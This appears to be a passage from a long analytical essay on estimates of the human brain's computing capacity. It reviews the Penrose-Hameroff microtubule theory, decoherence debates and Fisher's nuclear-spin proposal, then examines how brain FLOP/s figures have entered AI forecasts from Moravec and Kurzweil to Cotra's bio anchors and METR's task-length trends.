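In 2026, AI systems proved several major conjectures. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released that month. That problem concerns the limits of efficient calculation and had been open since the late 1970s. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

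These proofs do not refute the Gödel argument. Lucas and Penrose base that argument on a sentence that a given formal system cannot derive, and a Lean proof is a derivation within such a system. Lean can prove the Gödel sentence of ordinary arithmetic, but if Lean is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

The proofs do undermine a more intuitive idea that makes the argument attractive, that finding a deep proof takes insight no computation can supply. Penrose could reply that the AI systems relied on human understanding because they learned from proofs written by people. That might explain where their ability came from, but they still found the new proofs by computation, so a finite number of operations was enough to supply whatever insight these problems needed.

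### Quantum states in microtubules

A computer can calculate the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics, so Penrose looks for a non-computable process in a gap in current physics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, but a measurement finds only one of them, and physicists disagree about why. Penrose proposes that gravity is responsible. In his account, when an object is in two places at once, each position curves space and time differently, and the superposition collapses to one position after a time that depends on the size of the difference. He suspects that the outcome is not computable.

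Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff applied this idea to microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Their walls are made of units called tubulins, which can switch between two shapes. *Orchestrated reduction of quantum coherence in brain microtubules* proposes that tubulins across large parts of the brain enter a shared superposition, which grows for up to 500 milliseconds until it reaches the threshold set by gravity and collapses. In *Consciousness in the universe*, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) still hold that consciousness depends on these collapses.

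Even if the Gödel argument succeeds, it gives this theory little support, because it would not show which physical process is non-computable. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls the two issues completely distinct.

Microtubules have also produced some of the highest estimates of the brain's computing capacity. These treat each tubulin as a switch, as in this calculation from *Neurons-Synapses Neural Networks and Classical Computation in the Brain* (2018):

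10^9 tubulins per neuron × 10^7 switches per second = 10^16 operations per second per neuron

For 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^27 operations per second. Tuszynski (2006) assumed a gigabyte of microtubule storage in each of 10^10 neurons, changing about every nanosecond:

10^10 neurons × 10^9 bytes × 10^9 changes per second = 10^28 FLOP/s

He called this conservative. The figure of 10^21 also attributed to him would follow from the same storage if each byte changed only 100 times per second.

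These figures estimate how often parts might switch, not how much useful computation they do. The inputs are also uncertain. In one calculation by supporters of the theory, 10^9 tubulins take part across about 1,000 neurons, a tenth of the tubulins in each neuron. That implies 10^7 tubulins per neuron, a hundredth of the 10^9 above. If each of Tuszynski's operations erased one bit, the brain would need at least 30 million watts. Reversible quantum operations could avoid this limit, but only if the microtubules were extremely well isolated from their surroundings.

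### How long the states could last

Isolation is difficult because a superposition loses its quantum behaviour once the surroundings carry a record of which state the system is in. Physicists call this decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly decoherence would happen in the brain.

About a million sodium ions enter a neuron when it fires. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each of these ions would be both inside and outside the membrane. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to distinguish the two positions. For one ion, this takes about 10^-14 seconds. With a million ions, any of which can give the state away, it takes a millionth as long:

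10^-14 seconds ÷ 10^6 ions = 10^-20 seconds

Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance travelling along a microtubule in a superposition of different positions. The electric force from a single nearby ion would destroy the superposition in about 10^-13 seconds.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, agree that superpositions of firing and not firing are unlikely, but say that their theory does not use them. They also say that Tegmark analysed the wrong kind of microtubule state. In their theory, the superposed positions of a tubulin's atoms differ by only about the width of an atomic nucleus, roughly ten million times less than the 24 nanometres Tegmark assumed. They also replaced his electric charge with a dipole (a separated positive and negative charge) and allowed for the way the surrounding medium weakens electric forces. Together these changes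 lengthen the estimated time a superposition lasts to between 10^-5 and 10^-4 seconds, and the smaller separation accounts for most of the increase. They make the estimate another 1,000 times longer by assuming that a gel of the protein actin shields bundles of microtubules.

| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Decoherence of a firing neuron, Tegmark | 10^-20 to 10^-19 |
| Decoherence in a microtubule, Tegmark | 10^-13 |
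| Disturbance crossing a short microtubule | 5 × 10^-7 |
| Decoherence in a microtubule, Hagan and colleagues | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| Neuron firing | 10^-4 to 10^-3 |
| Decoherence with actin gel, Hagan and colleagues | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |
| Growth of the superposition before collapse | up to 0.5 |

Hagan and colleagues also found it suspicious that Tegmark's formula predicts faster decoherence at lower temperatures, the opposite of what experiments show. *Quantum Models of Mind* reports that this criticism is mistaken about the range of temperatures involved.

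Tegmark seems right about the states he analysed, but his number does not settle what happens to the much smaller displacements in the revised theory. The burden of proof is still on its supporters, who need both the tiny separations and the protective gel to reach the times they want. Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness* says that Hameroff and Penrose cite a measurement of apparent quantum coherence lasting up to 100 microseconds in single microtubules, which is 5,000 times shorter than 500 milliseconds. The article also reports that Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues demanded a precise description of the quantum states and how they become linked.

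Decoherence is an objection to only some quantum theories of the mind. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark, Henry Stapp explained that his theory depends on decoherence and does not use the effects that quantum computers exploit. His theory therefore gives no reason to think the brain gains computing power in the way a quantum computer does.

### Fisher's nuclear spins

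In 2015 the physicist Matthew Fisher proposed a way for quantum states to survive in a warm, wet brain. They would be stored in the spin of phosphorus nuclei, a quantum property that makes each nucleus behave like a tiny magnet. Electric forces from passing ions hardly affect this spin, so its quantum state can last far longer than that of an ion's position.

Fisher suggested that an enzyme splits the molecule pyrophosphate into two phosphates whose spins are entangled, meaning that the state of one is linked to that of the other. The phosphates would then join calcium ions to form clusters called Posner molecules, which would protect the spins. If two clusters with entangled spins entered different neurons and broke apart, the calcium they released could make the neurons fire in a coordinated way. The proposal would give the brain a form of quantum processing, but it does not involve non-computable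 processes.

Fisher's proposal relied on the spins staying entangled for many hours. In 2018 Thomas Player and Peter Hore calculated an upper limit of 37 minutes and argued that the real time was probably much shorter. In 2023 Shivang Agarwal and colleagues simulated Posner molecules and found that entanglement between them lasted less than a second. It lasted hundreds of seconds in smaller clusters of calcium phosphate, so a different form of the proposal might still work.

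Some experiments have looked for indirect evidence by comparing two lithium isotopes, which have different nuclear spins but nearly the same chemistry. In 2020 Aaron Ettenberg and colleagues gave them to rats that ketamine had made hyperactive, and lithium-6 calmed the rats for longer than lithium-7. In 2025 Joshua Straub and colleagues, including Fisher, reported that the isotope used affected how calcium phosphate particles formed in solution. Both results are compatible with a role for nuclear spin, but the isotopes also differ in mass by about 17%, and neither experiment detected entanglement or computation.

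### Tests of collapse and microtubules

Penrose relies on gravity-related collapse to supply the non-computable step in his claim about the brain. The most direct test of such collapse took place under 1.4 kilometres of rock at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. In a version of the theory developed by Lajos Diósi, collapse jostles charged particles, which should then emit faint radiation. In 2020 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported counting 576 photons with a germanium detector, where they expected about 506 from ordinary sources. The excess was far smaller than the simplest version of the theory predicts. Penrose's own version does not predict this radiation, so the result does not rule it out.

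Other experiments have tested whether microtubules matter for anaesthesia. In 2024 Sana Khan and colleagues gave eight rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, before exposing them to the anaesthetic isoflurane. On average, the rats took 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex of turning themselves upright. This suggests that isoflurane may act partly on microtubules. However, microtubules also transport materials inside neurons, so the drug could have changed the response without any unusual quantum effect.

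The clearest evidence of quantum effects in microtubules concerns tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light. In 2024, Nathan Babcock and colleagues found that tubulin re-emitted a larger share of the light it absorbed after it assembled into microtubules. This fits a quantum effect called superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together. In 2023, Aarat Kalra and colleagues found that absorbed energy travels several nanometres through a microtubule, and that two anaesthetics shorten this distance. Both teams used purified protein and an external light source. Their results support the claim that quantum effects occur in microtubules, but do not show that neurons use these effects to compute.

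### What it would cost to simulate a quantum brain

If the brain did turn out to be a quantum computer, simulating it directly could take far more computation than any estimate based on synapses. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Describing n qubits exactly can take 2^n numbers, and an operation on just one qubit can change all of them. At about 14 FLOPs per number, one operation on 50 qubits costs:

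2^50 numbers × 14 FLOPs ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOPs

With 100 qubits, simulating one operation takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOPs. Describing the state of 300 qubits would take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could simulate 10^9 linked tubulins this way. Other methods need much less computation when a system's parts are only weakly entangled, and rapid decoherence tends to keep entanglement weak.

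Performing the brain's tasks might take far less computation than simulating the brain. Quantum computers have very large known advantages only on certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, which people do badly. The advantage is smaller for searching an unsorted list, where a million quantum steps can replace about 10^12 ordinary ones. If the brain relied on such searches, the FLOP/s estimate would have to be higher, but nobody has identified a mental task that people do well and that ordinary computers could match only with that much extra computation.

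## How brain estimates enter forecasts of AI

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's FLOP/s in two main ways. From the 1970s, they used them to predict when a computer would be as fast as a brain, and later when such a computer would be cheap. Since about 2020, they have also used them to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system with human abilities.

### Waiting for a fast enough computer

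Hans Moravec's first estimate, in the early 1970s, was about 10^12 operations per second. AI researchers were then using computers a million times slower, and Moravec recalls that people found his number horribly pessimistic. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In 1974 Moravec calculated that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach 10^12 in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. No such project appeared, so he extrapolated the falling price of computing instead.

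By the 1990s, Moravec's estimate for the brain had risen to 10^14 instructions per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected supercomputers to pass that speed within a decade but doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. He argued that machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000, which he extrapolated would happen in the 2020s. His main evidence that faster hardware would lead to new abilities was that it had done so before. Programs that read printed text became good when ordinary computers reached 10 million instructions per second, and could learn unusual typefaces once computers passed 100 million.

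Moravec also used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the speed Moravec assigned to the brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate because Moravec had no separate measurement of that share.

Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure and a steeper trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for the brain, around 2023. The table compares these forecasts with what happened, treating an instruction or calculation as roughly one FLOP.

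| Forecast | Target per second | Predicted date | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 in a supercomputer | late 1990s | 1996 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 in a supercomputer | by about 2008 | 2005 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s | about 2020, with 16-bit numbers |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 in a supercomputer | by 2010 | 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 | about 2023 | not yet |

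Moravec's hardware forecasts held up well. Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, found that a billion FLOP/s cost about $3, compared with $1 on his extrapolated line. In 2020, Nvidia's RTX 3080, a gaming graphics card with a list price of $699, reached 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The same speed in 32-bit arithmetic still cost about $2,000 in 2025.

Kurzweil's forecast of what a $1,000 machine could do in 2023 was more than 100 times too high, mostly because he assumed that special circuits for neural networks, probably analog ones, would make each calculation at least 100 times cheaper than on a conventional chip. Without that assumption, his projection for 2023 is at most 2 × 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000, and gaming cards of the time delivered about 10^14.

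For years after supercomputers passed each estimate of the brain's capacity, nothing resembling human intelligence followed. The machines mostly ran physical simulations, as Moravec had predicted. AI advanced very quickly in the 2020s, but not because computers with the capacity Moravec estimated had become cheap. The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. A machine running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would have needed about 30 years to do that. Moravec had partly foreseen that training would need much more powerful computers. He wrote that computers at a factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, would do the learning and copy the results into each robot.

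In an exchange between Hanson and Moravec (1998), Hanson asked which computers drive progress in AI. He reasoned that if progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's machine, one could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Today's AI companies have come fairly close to giving a few researchers supercomputers.

Kurzweil later applied the method to all of humanity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how his 2005 book arrived at 2045 for the "singularity", a profound and disruptive change in human capability. He multiplied 10^16 calculations per second by 10^10 people to get 10^26, then looked for the date when each year's new computers would have a billion times that capacity. AI Impacts objects that he gives no reason why the change should come at a billion times human capacity and not when a year's new computers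 first match it, which he expected in the early 2030s, more than ten years sooner.

### Hardware in 2026

The next table divides the speed of several machines by four estimates of the brain's computational capacity: the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's range, and the 10^21 FLOP/s that he thinks is probably more than necessary. The last row is a hypothetical data centre that uses one gigawatt to run Rubin processors at 2,000 watts each, with no power left for cooling.

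| Machine | FLOP/s | Brains at 10^13 | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^17 | Brains at 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card, 16-bit | 2 × 10^14 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 2 × 10^-7 |
| One Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 400 | 4 | 0.04 | 4 × 10^-6 |
| LineShine supercomputer, 64-bit | 2.2 × 10^18 | 220,000 | 2,200 | 22 | 0.002 |
| 500,000 Rubins, 16-bit | 2 × 10^21 | 200 million | 2 million | 20,000 | 2 |

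The largest computing sites could therefore supply even 10^21 FLOP/s. A forecaster who still expects a long wait for human-level AI can hardly attribute it to a lack of raw computing speed, unless the forecast also requires that speed to be cheap.

### From running speed to training

An AI system has to learn before it can do anything, so later forecasts start from training compute. The simplest calculation treats a person's upbringing as a training run. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds:

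10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Thirty years of brain activity (FLOP) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | A tenth of GPT-3's training in 2020 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | A third of DeepSeek-V3's training in 2024 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | More than most Claude models released in 2026 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | Over 10,000 times most of those Claude models |

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates have usually been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, an Anthropic employee clarified that the total includes the later stages of training. A commenter there points out that the very largest models could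 have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

On Carlsmith's central estimate, 10^26 FLOP is about as much computation as a human brain performs over 100 upbringings. He makes a similar comparison in *Video and transcript of talk on AI welfare*, where a frontier training run is equivalent in computation to more than a thousand years of human experience.

The calculation assumes that a machine learns from experience as efficiently as a child does, and current models do not. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Running the finished model at ten tokens per second takes 7.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, so the computation used in training could run it at that speed for about 140,000 years. A person's upbringing corresponds to only 30 years of running a brain. Evolution may account for some of the difference, since a newborn's brain already has much useful structure and the calculation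 leaves out the computation that produced it.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model of this kind in 2020. She gave the lifetime calculation a weight of only 5%. In most of her model, the brain figure sets the size of the AI system:

1. Assume that the system takes about as many FLOP/s to run as the brain, with an adjustment for worse engineering.
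2. Convert that speed into a number of parameters.
3. Use trends in machine learning to estimate how much data a network of that size needs.
4. Multiply the amount of data by the computation needed to learn from each piece.

A higher brain estimate implies a larger network, which does more work on each piece of data and also needs more data. If the data grows in proportion to the network, a brain estimate ten times higher means that training takes 100 times as much computation. Cotra assumed that data grows somewhat more slowly than the network.

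The adjustment for engineering matters as much as the neuroscience. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* cites Cotra's estimate that AI would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain. That difference is larger than the gap between Carlsmith's central estimate and the top of his range.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that the date then comes from comparing the computation required with how fast the industry is gaining it. Cotra's central date was around 2050. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, finds her premises impressively accurate but the date about twenty years too late.

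### How far an order of magnitude moves a date

If the available computation grows by a factor g each year, a requirement ten times higher delays a forecast by 1 ÷ log₁₀ g years. The delay depends on which trend the forecaster is following:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Delay for one order of magnitude | Delay from 10^13 to 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, recent graphics processors | 1.3 times | 8.8 years | 35 years |
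| Computation per dollar, Kurzweil's rate for 2001 | 2 times | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| Largest data centre | 3.3 times | 1.9 years | 8 years |
| Largest data centre, with better algorithms | 20 times | 0.8 years | 3 years |

Shiller takes the first rate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The third comes from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. That measures capacity, not training runs, but other figures are close. A comment under *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the growth of training systems at twelvefold every two years, which also gives a delay of 1.9 years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, which gives a delay of 1.4 to 1.7 years.

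The last row adds progress in algorithms, which lets developers reach the same ability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates this progress at about sixfold a year. Algorithms would then account for about 60% of the combined progress from algorithms and data-centre growth, measured in orders of magnitude. This is at the lower end of the 60 to 80% that *My picture of the present in AI* suggests.

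Kurzweil wrote that errors of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would shift his dates by relatively few years. This is true for the largest AI companies, which have increased the computation they buy much faster than its price has fallen, but no longer for Moravec's question about a $1,000 machine, where Carlsmith's range of brain estimates alone spreads the answer over 35 years. If a model uses the brain figure twice, as Cotra's does, the delays can nearly double.

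The fast rates may not last. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects that once the top companies hold a much larger share of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend more on how quickly the industry makes new ones. A tenfold increase in compute would then take more years than it does now.

### Whether the brain figure is relevant

Steven Byrnes uses the brain only as an upper bound on what a mature AI system will need to run. In January 2023 he put the bound at about 10^14 FLOP/s, allowing one FLOP per synaptic event. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer of the time could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once someone had found the right algorithm and refined it for a few years. The median forecast on the website Metaculus was then 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a less demanding standard.

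Progress since then fits Byrnes's view better than theirs, because models that need about 10^12 FLOP/s to run at the speed of speech can do difficult intellectual work. But nobody has run a system with the full range of a leading scientist's abilities on a gaming computer, so his claim remains unconfirmed. The bound also can't be used to predict when this will happen, because someone still has to find an algorithm that would fit on such a machine.

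Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that brain estimates cannot predict when human-level AI will arrive. He reasoned that the computation an AI system needs falls as its designers learn more, so hardware does not have to reach any fixed level. He pointed out that a brain runs on 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts.

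The record since 2020 supports him on dates. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, a four- to eightfold reduction by 2026. At sixfold a year, the reduction would be nearly 50,000-fold. The difference of about four orders of magnitude is as wide as Carlsmith's whole range, and it concerns software progress, which neuroscience doesn't measure. Kaplan likewise attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms.

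Yudkowsky's objection does less to weaken the broader expectation behind these forecasts, that AI would improve greatly once researchers had far more computation. Moravec and Cotra were right about that. The lifetime calculation, which Cotra nearly dismissed, also looks better than the rest of her model, since language models became widely useful at around 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. But brain estimates between 10^13 and 10^21 FLOP/s produce results that span eight orders of magnitude, so one was likely to come close.

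The opposite concern is that Carlsmith's estimates are far too low. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. It gives Carlsmith's range as 10^15 to 10^21, but his range is 10^13 to 10^17, and the other numbers come from his probability judgements.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates a 0.4% chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. It uses the estimate of the brain's computation mainly in one step, which requires that running such an AI cost less than $25 per hour for each human equivalent. It gives this step a 16% probability, after allowing for AI to need up to 10,000 times more or less computation than the brain. It also forecasts that hardware will become at most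 about 100 times more efficient within 15 years.

Their forecast depends less on the brain than it first appears. Treating the cost step as certain, rather than 16% likely, raises the forecast to 2.5%. Making enough chips and power plants, which they consider 46% likely, also depends on how much computation AI needs, and treating that step as certain too raises the forecast to 5.4%. The forecast stays low because of the other eight steps, such as finding the algorithms (60%), learning faster than people do (40%) and avoiding wars that would derail progress (70%).

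At 10^20 FLOP/s, one human equivalent would occupy 25,000 Rubin processors. Models already do a good deal of skilled work with far less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This is strong evidence against using 10^20 FLOP/s as a guide to the cost of office work. It does not refute the forecast, which also requires cheap, capable robots and runs until 2043.

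### Forecasts that leave the brain out

METR's measurements also show how forecasters now manage without a brain estimate. The length of task that models can complete was about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues find that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. Starting from 27 hours, the trend would reach a working month of 170 hours in under ten months:

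log₂(170 ÷ 27) × 3.6 months = 9.6 months

Measuring AI systems on tasks also has problems, since the tasks are a narrow sample of human work and, according to the title of the METR report, capabilities are getting harder to measure. But new tests can correct the measurements within months, whereas better evidence about dendrites may take decades. Ho and colleagues similarly combine many tests into one scale of ability, without assuming how ability depends on training compute.

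Training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) presents Kaplan's data on three successive Claude models with almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index still rose from 130 to 133 to 140 because of reinforcement learning, a later stage. A forecast that converted a brain estimate into an amount of pretraining would have missed this improvement.

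The brain figure still matters for proposals to control AI by controlling chips. Byrnes made his estimate partly because governments could monitor a few giant data centres but not millions of gaming computers. backslashN sees a similar problem with training, because an agreement that covers only the largest clusters is less effective if training a frontier model takes less than 10^26 FLOP.

### Counting digital minds

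Another current use runs the old calculation in reverse. Instead of asking when a computer will match one brain, it asks how many minds the world's computers could support. Shiller gives an example for 2050, with 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s worldwide, 0.1% of it devoted to digital minds, and 10^18 FLOP for each second of a mind's experience:

2 × 10^25 × 0.001 ÷ 10^18 = 20,000 minds

He writes "two thousand" in words, but the number beside it is correct. Replacing 10^18 with estimates of the human brain changes the answer greatly. Shiller's other method, based on consumer demand, predicts a median of 1.3 billion minds for 2050. The last column of the table shows the share of the world's computation needed to run that many at once.

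| FLOP/s per mind | Minds on 0.1% of the 2050 total | Share of the total needed for 1.3 billion minds |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 billion | 0.07% |
| 10^15 | 20 million | 7% |
| 10^17 | 200,000 | 670% |
| 10^18 | 20,000 | 6,700% |

Shiller concludes that computation is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds. With the numbers in his example, that conclusion holds if each mind needs up to about 10^15 FLOP/s, but it fails at 10^17 unless most of the minds are switched off for much of the day. Some would be, since he expects a robot pet to be active for only about three hours a day.

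But a digital mind doesn't have to use as much computation as a human brain. A language model that produces words at a normal speaking pace using 10^12 FLOP/s might have several of the traits that Shiller looks for. The brain estimate is most useful here for hypothetical minds that copy human ones. For other digital minds, developers' figures for the computation needed to run their models are a better starting point.
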